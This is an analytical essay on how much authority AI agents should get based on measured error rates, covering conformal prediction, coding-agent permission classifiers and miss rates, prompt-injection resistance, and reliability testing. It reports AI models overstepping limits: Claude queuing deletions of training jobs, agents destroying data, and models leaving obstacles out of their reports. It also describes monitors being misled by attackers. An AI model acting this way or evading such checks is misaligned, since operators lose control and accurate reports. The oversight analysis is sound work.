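When the robot is in use, KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is at or above the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.90, only that bowl remains and the robot uses it without asking.

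The guarantee comes from ranking the 400 examples and one new case by the probability the model assigned to the correct option. If the new case comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to land in any of the 401 places, so the chance that its correct option reaches the threshold is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. When it does, the robot either carries out that option or lets the person choose it.

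The argument does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A weak model often gives the correct option a low probability, which lowers the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the last two options on the list, the system still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM 2.

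An unlucky set of 400 examples could still produce a threshold that is too high. To be 99% sure of meeting the target error rate, the team therefore calibrated for a lower one. For a target of 15%, their formula requires calibrating for about 11%. For tasks with several steps, where one choice affects the next, they calibrated on whole tasks and scored each task by the step at which the model gave the correct option its lowest probability.

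They tested KnowNo on two physical robots, one that sorted toy food on a table according to a person's tastes and one that worked in an office kitchen:

| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Right plan without help | 41% | 62% |
| Right plan with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the robot asked for help | 92% | 67% |

The plans met both targets. A simpler method that added up the model's probabilities chose equally good plans but asked for help more often, in every sorting task and in 81% of the kitchen tasks. However, the kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, well short of 85%. The guarantee assumes that the robot has an accurate description of its surroundings and can physically carry out its chosen actions.

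The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. By Azevedo's standard, the 76% of plans that were right in the sorting test is a corrected rate, and the raw rate is 41%. The robot needed answers from a person in nearly every task, so the corrected rate is a reason to let it work with someone nearby to answer questions, but not to let it work alone.

The most fragile assumption is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Ren and colleagues drew both from the same source, but a robot that moves to another kitchen may encounter objects and requests that the 400 examples did not include, and the guarantee then no longer holds. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. A robot could meet an 85% target while choosing wrongly every time a metal bowl was involved, as long as such cases were rare enough.

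Later work addresses both problems. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) deals with models that change after calibration, and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) covers when a model should decline to decide because conditions have changed. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies a related method to agents' tool calls, controlling risk separately for different roles instead of only on average.

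Other researchers measure the agent and its reviewer together. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient's kidneys failed within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence score, and a policy determined which answers went to a clinician. For each system, the team looked for the cheapest policy that met a reliability target, then tested it unchanged on cases not used to choose it.

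Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. A hospital that granted authority by error rate alone would treat the two models as equals, although GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review.

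## The case for letting capable models act directly

Most of the designs described so far send their hardest cases to a person. A coding agent can produce hundreds of such cases in a day, and many developers approve them without reading them. The least restrictive view is that a capable model should act directly, because most restrictions do more harm than the errors they prevent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) set a long-term goal of building agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees. They don't think that is possible yet, though a footnote says it may be as soon as late 2026.

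### Planning by acting

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test, and the error message names a file the developer never mentioned. The agent opens the file, finds a call to an outside library, looks up the library's version and discovers that the latest release renamed a function. It can write the fix only after learning this. Nobody could have planned these steps in advance, because each depended on the result of the one before. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-dependent, and a planner that never sees the data cannot reliably do it.

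Browser agents tie planning to acting even more closely. An agent that works from screenshots might request a click at some point on the screen, and the same click could show more search results or buy a plane ticket. To tell which, a checker would have to look at the page and understand it about as well as the planner does. It would also read any instructions an attacker had planted there.

This is a strong argument against designs that fix the whole plan in advance or hide data from the planner. It is weaker against designs that check each call, such as AGENTCAP, because the planner still sees every result and can change course.

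### Robots without a separate planner

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs robot movements directly. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, outputs each movement as a short string of numbers, much as a language model outputs words. The numbers set how far the robot's hand moves and turns and what the gripper does. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the network outputs the next movement.

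Such a network need not write down a plan. If the cup slips, the next movement can correct the grip without any step called "correct the grip". Designers therefore have no separate planner to restrict to advising. KnowNo would have no written options to rank, and the program that Liu and colleagues used to reject invalid steps would have no named steps to inspect. Some developers add a second model that splits long jobs into short instructions for the network. That model is a planner in the usual sense, but the network that moves the arm still has no planner that can be separated from it.

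The robot can still have a safety filter that overrides the network. The filter needs only the proposed movement and the positions of nearby objects, so it can slow an arm that is about to hit someone, whatever kind of network controls the arm. It can't detect that the arm is putting a metal bowl in the microwave. The proposed rule also still applies, with the whole network as one component, but if the network doesn't qualify to act alone, there may be no suitable checker for mistakes like that one.

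### Controls built for older models

When Kambhampati and colleagues proposed their critics, GPT-4 solved about a third of their block puzzles. A company that fixed the division of labor between planners and critics then would now be holding back much better planners. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has sections on approvals and on instructions written for earlier models.

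Newer models also overstep less often in some tests. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

But newer models can be worse in some ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that two successors performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work. A fixed division can therefore become too loose as well as too strict. Measuring each new model, as the proposed rule requires, would deal with both problems.

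### Approval without attention

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

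Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers with real code at stake might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because the study supports a change to its product. Still, the gap is very large.

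Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips them. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of their coworkers let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. One settings file let Codex launch another copy of itself with protections off, without asking. Asking for approval too often can thus leave the planner with more authority than a looser rule that people are willing to keep.

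However, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may reject a plan only because they wanted something different, so this rate doesn't measure how well people spot danger. But it does suggest that people read a request when it is infrequent and the answer matters to them, which is a reason to keep asking but less often.

### How coding and browser agents grant authority

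Both companies now let the planner act alone where damage is limited, and run an automated check before its other actions. OpenAI's stated principle for Codex is that everyday, low-risk actions inside a bounded environment should be frictionless, while riskier ones should stop for review.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a requested action proceeds:

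1. File reads, searches and other actions that change nothing run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the developer can review them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is itself a language model. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
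4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the planner's tool calls. It doesn't receive the planner's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the planner about suspicious text.

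When the classifier refuses an action, Claude looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person decides what to do. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. For those, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. By default, the planner may read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an optional mode in which a second Codex agent, instead of a person, reviews requests to go beyond these limits. The second agent also reviews the browser tool's first visit to each website. A person still has to approve each desktop application that Codex operates.

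Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer sees the results of tool calls and can run its own read-only checks. This gives it more information for judging an action, but also gives an attacker a way to reach it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After these refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times.

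### Published error rates

Both developers publish the share of dangerous actions their checkers miss. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert attacks into records of real coding sessions.

| Checker | Test cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first version | 52 real actions that exceeded what an employee had asked for | 17% |
| Claude Code, first version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
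| Claude Code, August 2026 | Dangerous commands from the study with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |
| Codex | Synthetic actions beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| Codex | Three kinds of synthetic prompt injection | 0.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes by a planner that nobody is attacking, but it is also the least precise. It comes from only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, and its 95% upper bound is about 28%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as authorized by the user. A request to "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, does not authorize overwriting the project's history.

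False alarms are much rarer. The first version of Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The classifier's quick first answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions but missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Since users approve nearly everything, the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%.

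A stress test described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* found much worse results. Its 128 server and project maintenance scenarios varied in how precisely the user had specified the task and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode, running with Claude Sonnet 4.6, let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier because an earlier step had allowed them. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it.

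The 81% miss rate shows that the rate depends strongly on the cases tested, and that testing a classifier alone can overstate the protection a user gets. It does not estimate the miss rate in normal use, because the testers designed these scenarios to be difficult and another Claude model labeled the actions, with some human verification.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

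### A measured check on an unmeasured planner

Auto mode and Auto-review partly implement the proposed rule. Nobody knows the planner's error rate precisely, but its riskier actions take effect only if a component with published error rates approves them. The rule would also require knowing that component's error rate precisely enough for the conditions of use, and setting a limit that the rate must meet. The planner also keeps full authority over actions that no component checks.

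Even an exact miss rate would not tell an operator how much harm to expect, because

share of actions that are dangerous and executed = share of proposals that are dangerous × miss rate

If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, a planner that proposes one in every 10,000 calls gets one past it about every 59,000 calls, and a planner that proposes one in every 100 calls gets one past it about every 590. The planner's error rate therefore affects safety unless the classifier misses nothing, as would be true of the sound critic Kambhampati and colleagues wanted.

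The size of each mistake also matters. An agent that makes 100 wrong refunds of $60 in 10,000 actions costs the shop $6,000. An agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 actions has a much lower error rate, but it costs the shop far more if that mistake destroys records worth $1 million. Agents have destroyed data in practice, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 attempted actions its users had not asked for, though at low absolute rates.

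In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The classifier blocked the commands. Thousands of correct file edits beforehand would have been weak evidence of whether Claude would do this.

### Resistance to prompt injection

If models could resist planted instructions on their own, the security argument for restricting them would be much weaker. Models have quickly become better at this. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which arrive in material such as web pages, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection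 benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan.

Resistance to indirect injection still varies between models of the same generation. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a figure for GPT-6 Sol that implies about 14 times as many successful attacks as for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and also uses it in these tests, so attackers with different methods may succeed more often.

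The best evidence for trusting the model itself comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 indirect attacks ten times each against Claude Code and Codex:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

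In this test, Claude models without a classifier resisted more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one, so using a more resistant planner helped more than adding a classifier. Claude left almost no attacks for the classifier to stop, so the test can't show how much the classifier adds to Claude's own resistance.

The attacks' true success rate may be higher than the observed zero. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, the 95% upper bound would be 0.4%, but if each of the 72 attacks counts only once, it is 4.1%. The attacks were also optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to the models in the test.

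Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. Newer models would probably do better, but statistical defenses have often failed once attackers could adapt to them.

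Neither company treats its checker as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its study suggests this will work only if review requests are rare enough that people keep reading them.

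## Can a planner's error rate be measured well enough?

If people can review only a few requests, somebody has to decide which of a planner's actions may go ahead without review. That decision depends on how often those actions are wrong.

Suppose the shop will let its planner issue refunds on its own only if it makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 complaints. By the formula behind the 3/n rule, the planner must handle 29,956 complaints in a row without a mistake to show this at 95% confidence. At 10,000 complaints a month, the trial lasts three months. Someone must also check whether each decision was right. At five minutes per decision, this takes about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

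A single mistake raises the total to about 47,000 complaints. A planner that is good enough can also fail the trial. If its true error rate is one in 20,000, half the shop's limit, it has a 22% chance of handling 30,000 complaints without a mistake. At one in 100,000, the chance is still only 74%.

### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) applied the same arithmetic to a far stricter limit. They considered flight software whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must stay below one in a billion. Software that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years. Even then, engineers would have seen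 only one failure, too few for a good estimate.

The two NASA researchers also examined ways to get by with less testing. One is to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, then extend the curve. For one program with published data, the curve reached the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers who work from the same specification may make the same mistakes. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

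Testing also can't establish whether versions of very reliable software fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

Butler and Finelli found one favorable case, a system that receives inputs rarely but runs quickly in a test. If it receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years, or 16 days if it receives one input a month. For other systems, they thought engineers must either accept a weaker requirement or give up on establishing reliability by experiment. Engineers could still use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, but no experiment could show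 how much it helps at such low failure rates.

A refund planner resembles the favorable case. Complaints arrive every few minutes, and the shop can run thousands of old ones through copies of the planner in an afternoon. Deciding whether the answers were right is slower, a difficulty that Butler and Finelli also mention.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered evidence such as test results, redundancy and a record of good engineering practice. Combining these supports a stronger claim than any one of them alone, but they judged that the result would often fall short of real requirements by several orders of magnitude. They advised admitting this openly. An operator could leave the system out of service, use it with limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement, at least at first,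 and defend that as a decision about acceptable risk.

Littlewood and Strigini's view later changed in one respect that matters for AI agents. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubt was now whether the tests themselves could be trusted. An operator has to trust both the simulated environment and the *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct. They also rejected the fixed limits others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. What evidence can show depends on the system, and they urged engineers to choose designs that make evidence easier to collect.

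According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

These arguments still allow planners to act in many cases. Testing can show that a planner makes no more than one mistake in 10,000 refunds, but it can't show that a planner destroys no more than one customer database in a billion actions. The same limit would apply if ordinary code issued the commands.

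### Small errors over many steps

An agent's tasks often take dozens of steps, and a low error rate per step can still ruin many of them. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent and one mistake spoils the task, the share of tasks that succeed is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

To finish 99% of 50-step tasks, the planner can err on at most about one step in 5,000. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about 14,900 steps without a mistake. The operator could instead test whole tasks and would need 299 in a row without a failure, which is about the same number of steps. Counting steps therefore saves no testing, and counting tasks doesn't require the steps within a task to be independent.

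A planner's errors are rarely independent. Suppose a planner makes all its mistakes in 2% of its 50-step tasks, where it misunderstands the request and gets half the steps wrong. It still gets 99% of steps right overall, but it completes 98% of its tasks instead of the 61% expected if errors were independent. A coding agent that runs its tests and repairs what it broke will also do better than that assumption predicts. An agent can do worse if, for instance, the later steps of a long job are harder than the ones on which its developers measured it.

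### Planning tests with a mechanical judge

A planner's errors are easiest to count when a program can judge every action. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) made this possible for 50 tasks, such as assigning internet traffic to servers and hospital patients to beds. The planner read a plain English description of each task but never saw the formal model, which specified what each action requires and changes. A conventional program could use that model to check whether an action was possible and whether the plan reached its goal. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

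The team tested each language model offline, where it wrote a complete plan, and online, where it acted one step at a time. The online agent could inspect the current situation at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt. The best offline planner solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5%), while the best online agent solved 16 (40%). Both used GPT-4o.

The tasks were no harder online, because an agent could have gathered the same description, written a full plan and then carried it out. The team proved that this would do at least as well as planning offline. The agents mostly failed by attempting impossible actions, and they had inspected the situation before only 7.3% of their actions. An operator who measured how often GPT-4o's written plans failed and then let it act step by step would have relied on the wrong error rate, even though the model and the tasks were the same.

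The percentages are out of date. The four models came from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, and none was trained for long reasoning. Each configuration attempted each task only once, and the sample was so small that, offline, two methods had to differ by at least 25 percentage points for the team's statistical test to distinguish them. But the approach works for any model. Where a formal model exists, a program can judge 30,000 attempts with almost no effort, which removes the 2,500 hours of checking.

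The systems recognized an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. A test made up of solvable tasks would not have revealed this weakness. Similarly, the shop would not learn whether its planner has the same weakness if it tested the planner only on complaints that have a correct answer under its refund policy.

Designers can write a formal model only if they know what each action requires and what counts as success. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines a planner's reliability as the probability that it plans and carries out a successful response to each request before a deadline. This definition works for a machine with a fixed list of requests. But if the shop tells its agent to keep customers happy, two managers may disagree about whether a particular $60 refund was a mistake, and more trials won't resolve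 their disagreement.

### What an average success rate leaves out

Two planners with the same error rate can differ in ways that matter to whoever gives them authority. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined 12 measures for them:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
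- *Robustness* is whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and rephrased instructions.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds and separates its successes from its failures.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

To measure how consistent the results were, the team ran every task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, and four successes out of five give 0.36. Two planners that are both right 80% of the time can therefore score differently. One that always fails on the same fifth of complaints scores 1, while one that fails one run in five on every complaint scores 0.36. The shop can learn which complaints to withhold from the first planner, but it can't predict when the second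 will fail.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability rose only slightly. The models usually coped when a tool failed or a data format changed. Many coped less well with changes in wording, so an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but mishandle "end my plan". Recent models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but they were not consistently better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and on one of the two benchmarks some of the newest were worse at it.

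Reliability rose slowly partly because the team designed its measures of reliability to be independent of accuracy. By these measures, an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. A shop would still prefer a newer model that gets more complaints right, even if its remaining errors are as erratic as before. The study also ended before GPT-6 Astra. The study's more lasting lesson is that an error rate holds only for the wording, tools and data formats in the test. A tester can vary these deliberately to see how much the rate changes.

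One of the benchmarks, τ-bench, resembles the refund shop. Its agents talk to simulated airline customers, change bookings and issue refunds. The most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

Earlier researchers had found faults, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A planner that got all 26 right could still have an error rate of up to 10.9% at 95% confidence. Running each task five times gives more information about consistency, but it adds no new tasks. Littlewood and Strigini's doubt about oracles applies here, since nearly half of the original tasks were unfit for judging the planner.

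### Which component made the mistake?

To grant authority to components one by one, operators need an error rate for each. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues measured these rates in three systems that search the web and write reports with citations (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, 2026). In each system, some components summarize or extract what the searches find, researcher components turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The team sampled up to 200 outputs per component from 20 reports and compared each with the component's input.

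| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's mistake rate | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Researcher's mistake rate | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Mistake rate when summarizing or extracting from one document | 3.8% | 0.9% to 6.4% | 14.9% |
| Share of errors in the final report that began with the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

Mistake rates are by far the lowest for the narrow job of taking extracts from one document. When AI-Q's search component instead summarized all the documents from a search together, its mistake rate was 62%. Even the lowest rate in the table, 0.9%, is uncertain, because it comes from one mistake in 110 sentences, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.2%.

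In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrators made far fewer mistakes than the researcher agents working under them, probably because the orchestrators ran on stronger models. TrajectoryKit, which used one small model throughout, had the worst orchestrator of the three. A designer who assumed that planners are unreliable and the components below them are dependable would have been wrong about two of the three systems.

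A component with a low error rate could still cause a large share of the errors in the final reports. AI-Q's researcher agents made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences but caused only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports, because much of what they wrote was left out. The orchestrator wrote the final text, so its mistakes went straight to the reader.

These figures also depend on what counts as a mistake. Hirsch and colleagues counted missing and incomplete citations as well as claims that the component's sources did not support. Unsupported claims made up 31% of the AI-Q orchestrator's mistakes and 79% of its researchers'. Counting only unsupported claims lowers the orchestrator's error rate from 30.9% to about 10% and the researchers' from 70.8% to about 56%.

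Blame can be hard to assign even with the full logs. The judge in this study was a language model, GPT-5 mini. On a sample of 50 sentences, its verdict matched the human reviewers' final verdict 76% of the time, and the reviewers sometimes disagreed and needed a third person to decide. That agreement is high enough to establish that AI-Q's researchers did worse than its single-document extracts, but not to rank MS-Agent's researchers, at 46.6%, above TrajectoryKit's, at 50%.

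When errors are rare, an imperfect judge's false alarms can make up most of the measured error rate. If the shop's planner is wrong once in 1,000 complaints, and the judge catches every mistake but also marks 1% of correct decisions as wrong, the measured error rate will be about 1.1%, or 11 times the true one. Running more trials would make this figure more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

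The rules for assigning blame are open to dispute. Hirsch and colleagues judge each component only against what it received. Suppose a customer admits to giving the wrong address, a summarizer tells the shop's planner that the address was right, and the planner issues a refund. Under this rule, the summarizer made the mistake. A manager might reasonably answer that the planner should have checked the address before paying. If such mistakes always count against the summarizer, a planner can keep a clean record by leaving difficult reading to other components. The method would also find no mistake in a summary that left out the address, because it checks only what a summary states.

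### Different work, different rates

A planner that does several kinds of work has several error rates. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

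The agent's average success rate over both kinds of work depends on the mix of tasks, so it can change even if the agent doesn't. If half its tasks were monitoring and half were writing this code, it would succeed at 52% of them. If nine in ten were monitoring, the rate would be about 74%. An agent could thus earn authority on easy work and then use it on hard work. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose measuring a model's uneven abilities as a profile because a model may do expert work and still fail at things most people find simple.

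OpenAI's figures are success rates without intervention, so they don't translate directly into error rates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, describes the 75% of coding tasks that agents didn't complete without intervention as failures. Agents may have completed some of these after a person stepped in, and an agent that stops to ask for help has done much less harm than one that installs broken code.

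The rates also change quickly. The agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise does not measure improvement in the models alone. Whatever the cause, a record from March would be a poor guide for an operator in October.

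Testing has trouble keeping up as models change. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The shop's trial of 30,000 complaints takes three months, and its supplier may release a new model before the trial ends.

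The shop can partly solve this by reusing old complaints. Once it knows the right decision for 30,000 of them, it can run them through each new model and compare the answers automatically, so only the first round of checking is slow. It could also keep the old model until the new one has passed. But this works only for decisions that depend on the written file. If the new planner asks the customer a question that the old one never asked, the records won't contain the customer's answer. Old complaints are also still a poor guide to the holiday rush, just as KnowNo's calibration in one kitchen is a poor guide to its performance in another.

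### Are tools any better known?

Judging a tool's dependability from its long logs assumes that future inputs will resemble the logged ones. Butler and Finelli point out that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and whether they cause a failure depends on the inputs. A tool therefore has an error rate only for a particular stream of inputs, and in an agent those inputs come from the planner.

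Suppose the refund tool's 10,000 logged calls consisted of 9,000 card refunds, of which 45 failed, and 1,000 gift-card refunds, of which 55 failed. That makes 100 failures, the 1% on record. Then the shop installs a new planner that uses gift cards for half of all refunds. In the next 10,000 calls, about 25 card refunds and 275 gift-card refunds should fail, or 3% in total. The tool's code hasn't changed, but the new planner has caused a distribution shift in the tool's inputs, which raises its true error rate well above the 1.2% upper bound.

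An attacker or a confused planner can change the error rate much more by sending inputs that no earlier caller sent. For example, the Tymshare compiler ran correctly until someone gave it the name of the billing file.

Tools are still easier to check than planners. A refund request has a few fields, such as an order number, an amount and a payment method, so engineers can divide the possible inputs into kinds and test each one. For simple code, they can sometimes prove that every permitted input gives the right result, which no test of a planner's free-text input can do. Littlewood and Strigini caution that, as of 2011, nobody was counting how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. A shell lacks these advantages because it accepts almost any command.

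Dividing by kind can also fix the refund tool's record. For card refunds, 45 failures in 9,000 calls give an upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate. For gift cards, 55 failures in 1,000 give about 7%. Under the shop's 2% limit, the tool qualifies to execute card refunds but not gift-card refunds, whichever planner calls it.

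## Does a planner that only advises still decide what happens?

The main objection to granting authority by error rate is that a dependable tool will also carry out bad instructions. For example, a tool that qualifies to issue card refunds will pay any card refund the planner requests, including one the shop doesn't owe. A planner that formally only advises may therefore still decide what happens.

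### A thousand payments

Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 payments, 2% of them wrong, and passes them to a transfer tool that errs once in a million uses. Twenty wrong payments go out, the same 20 that would go out if the planner moved the money itself. A perfect transfer tool would hardly help. Over a million payments, it would prevent about one mistake, while the planner would still make 20,000.

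Now suppose the shop puts a check between the planner and the tool. If the check catches 90% of wrong payments, it stops 18 of the 20 and lets two through. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of correct payments, it blocks 49 of the other 980. The shop has to sort out 67 blocked payments, nearly three quarters of them correct, but it makes a tenth as many wrong payments as before. This reduction comes entirely from the check, not from the reliability of the tool that executes the payments.

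The proposed rule therefore protects the shop only if the component that approves each payment has a well-known error rate at judging which payments the shop owes. A long record of transferring money correctly is no evidence that a component can make that judgment.

The check must also be independent, so that whatever misled the planner doesn't mislead the check too. Suppose ten of the 20 wrong payments come from a false entry in the customer records, and the check uses the same records. It misses all ten and catches nine of the other ten, so 11 wrong payments go out instead of two.

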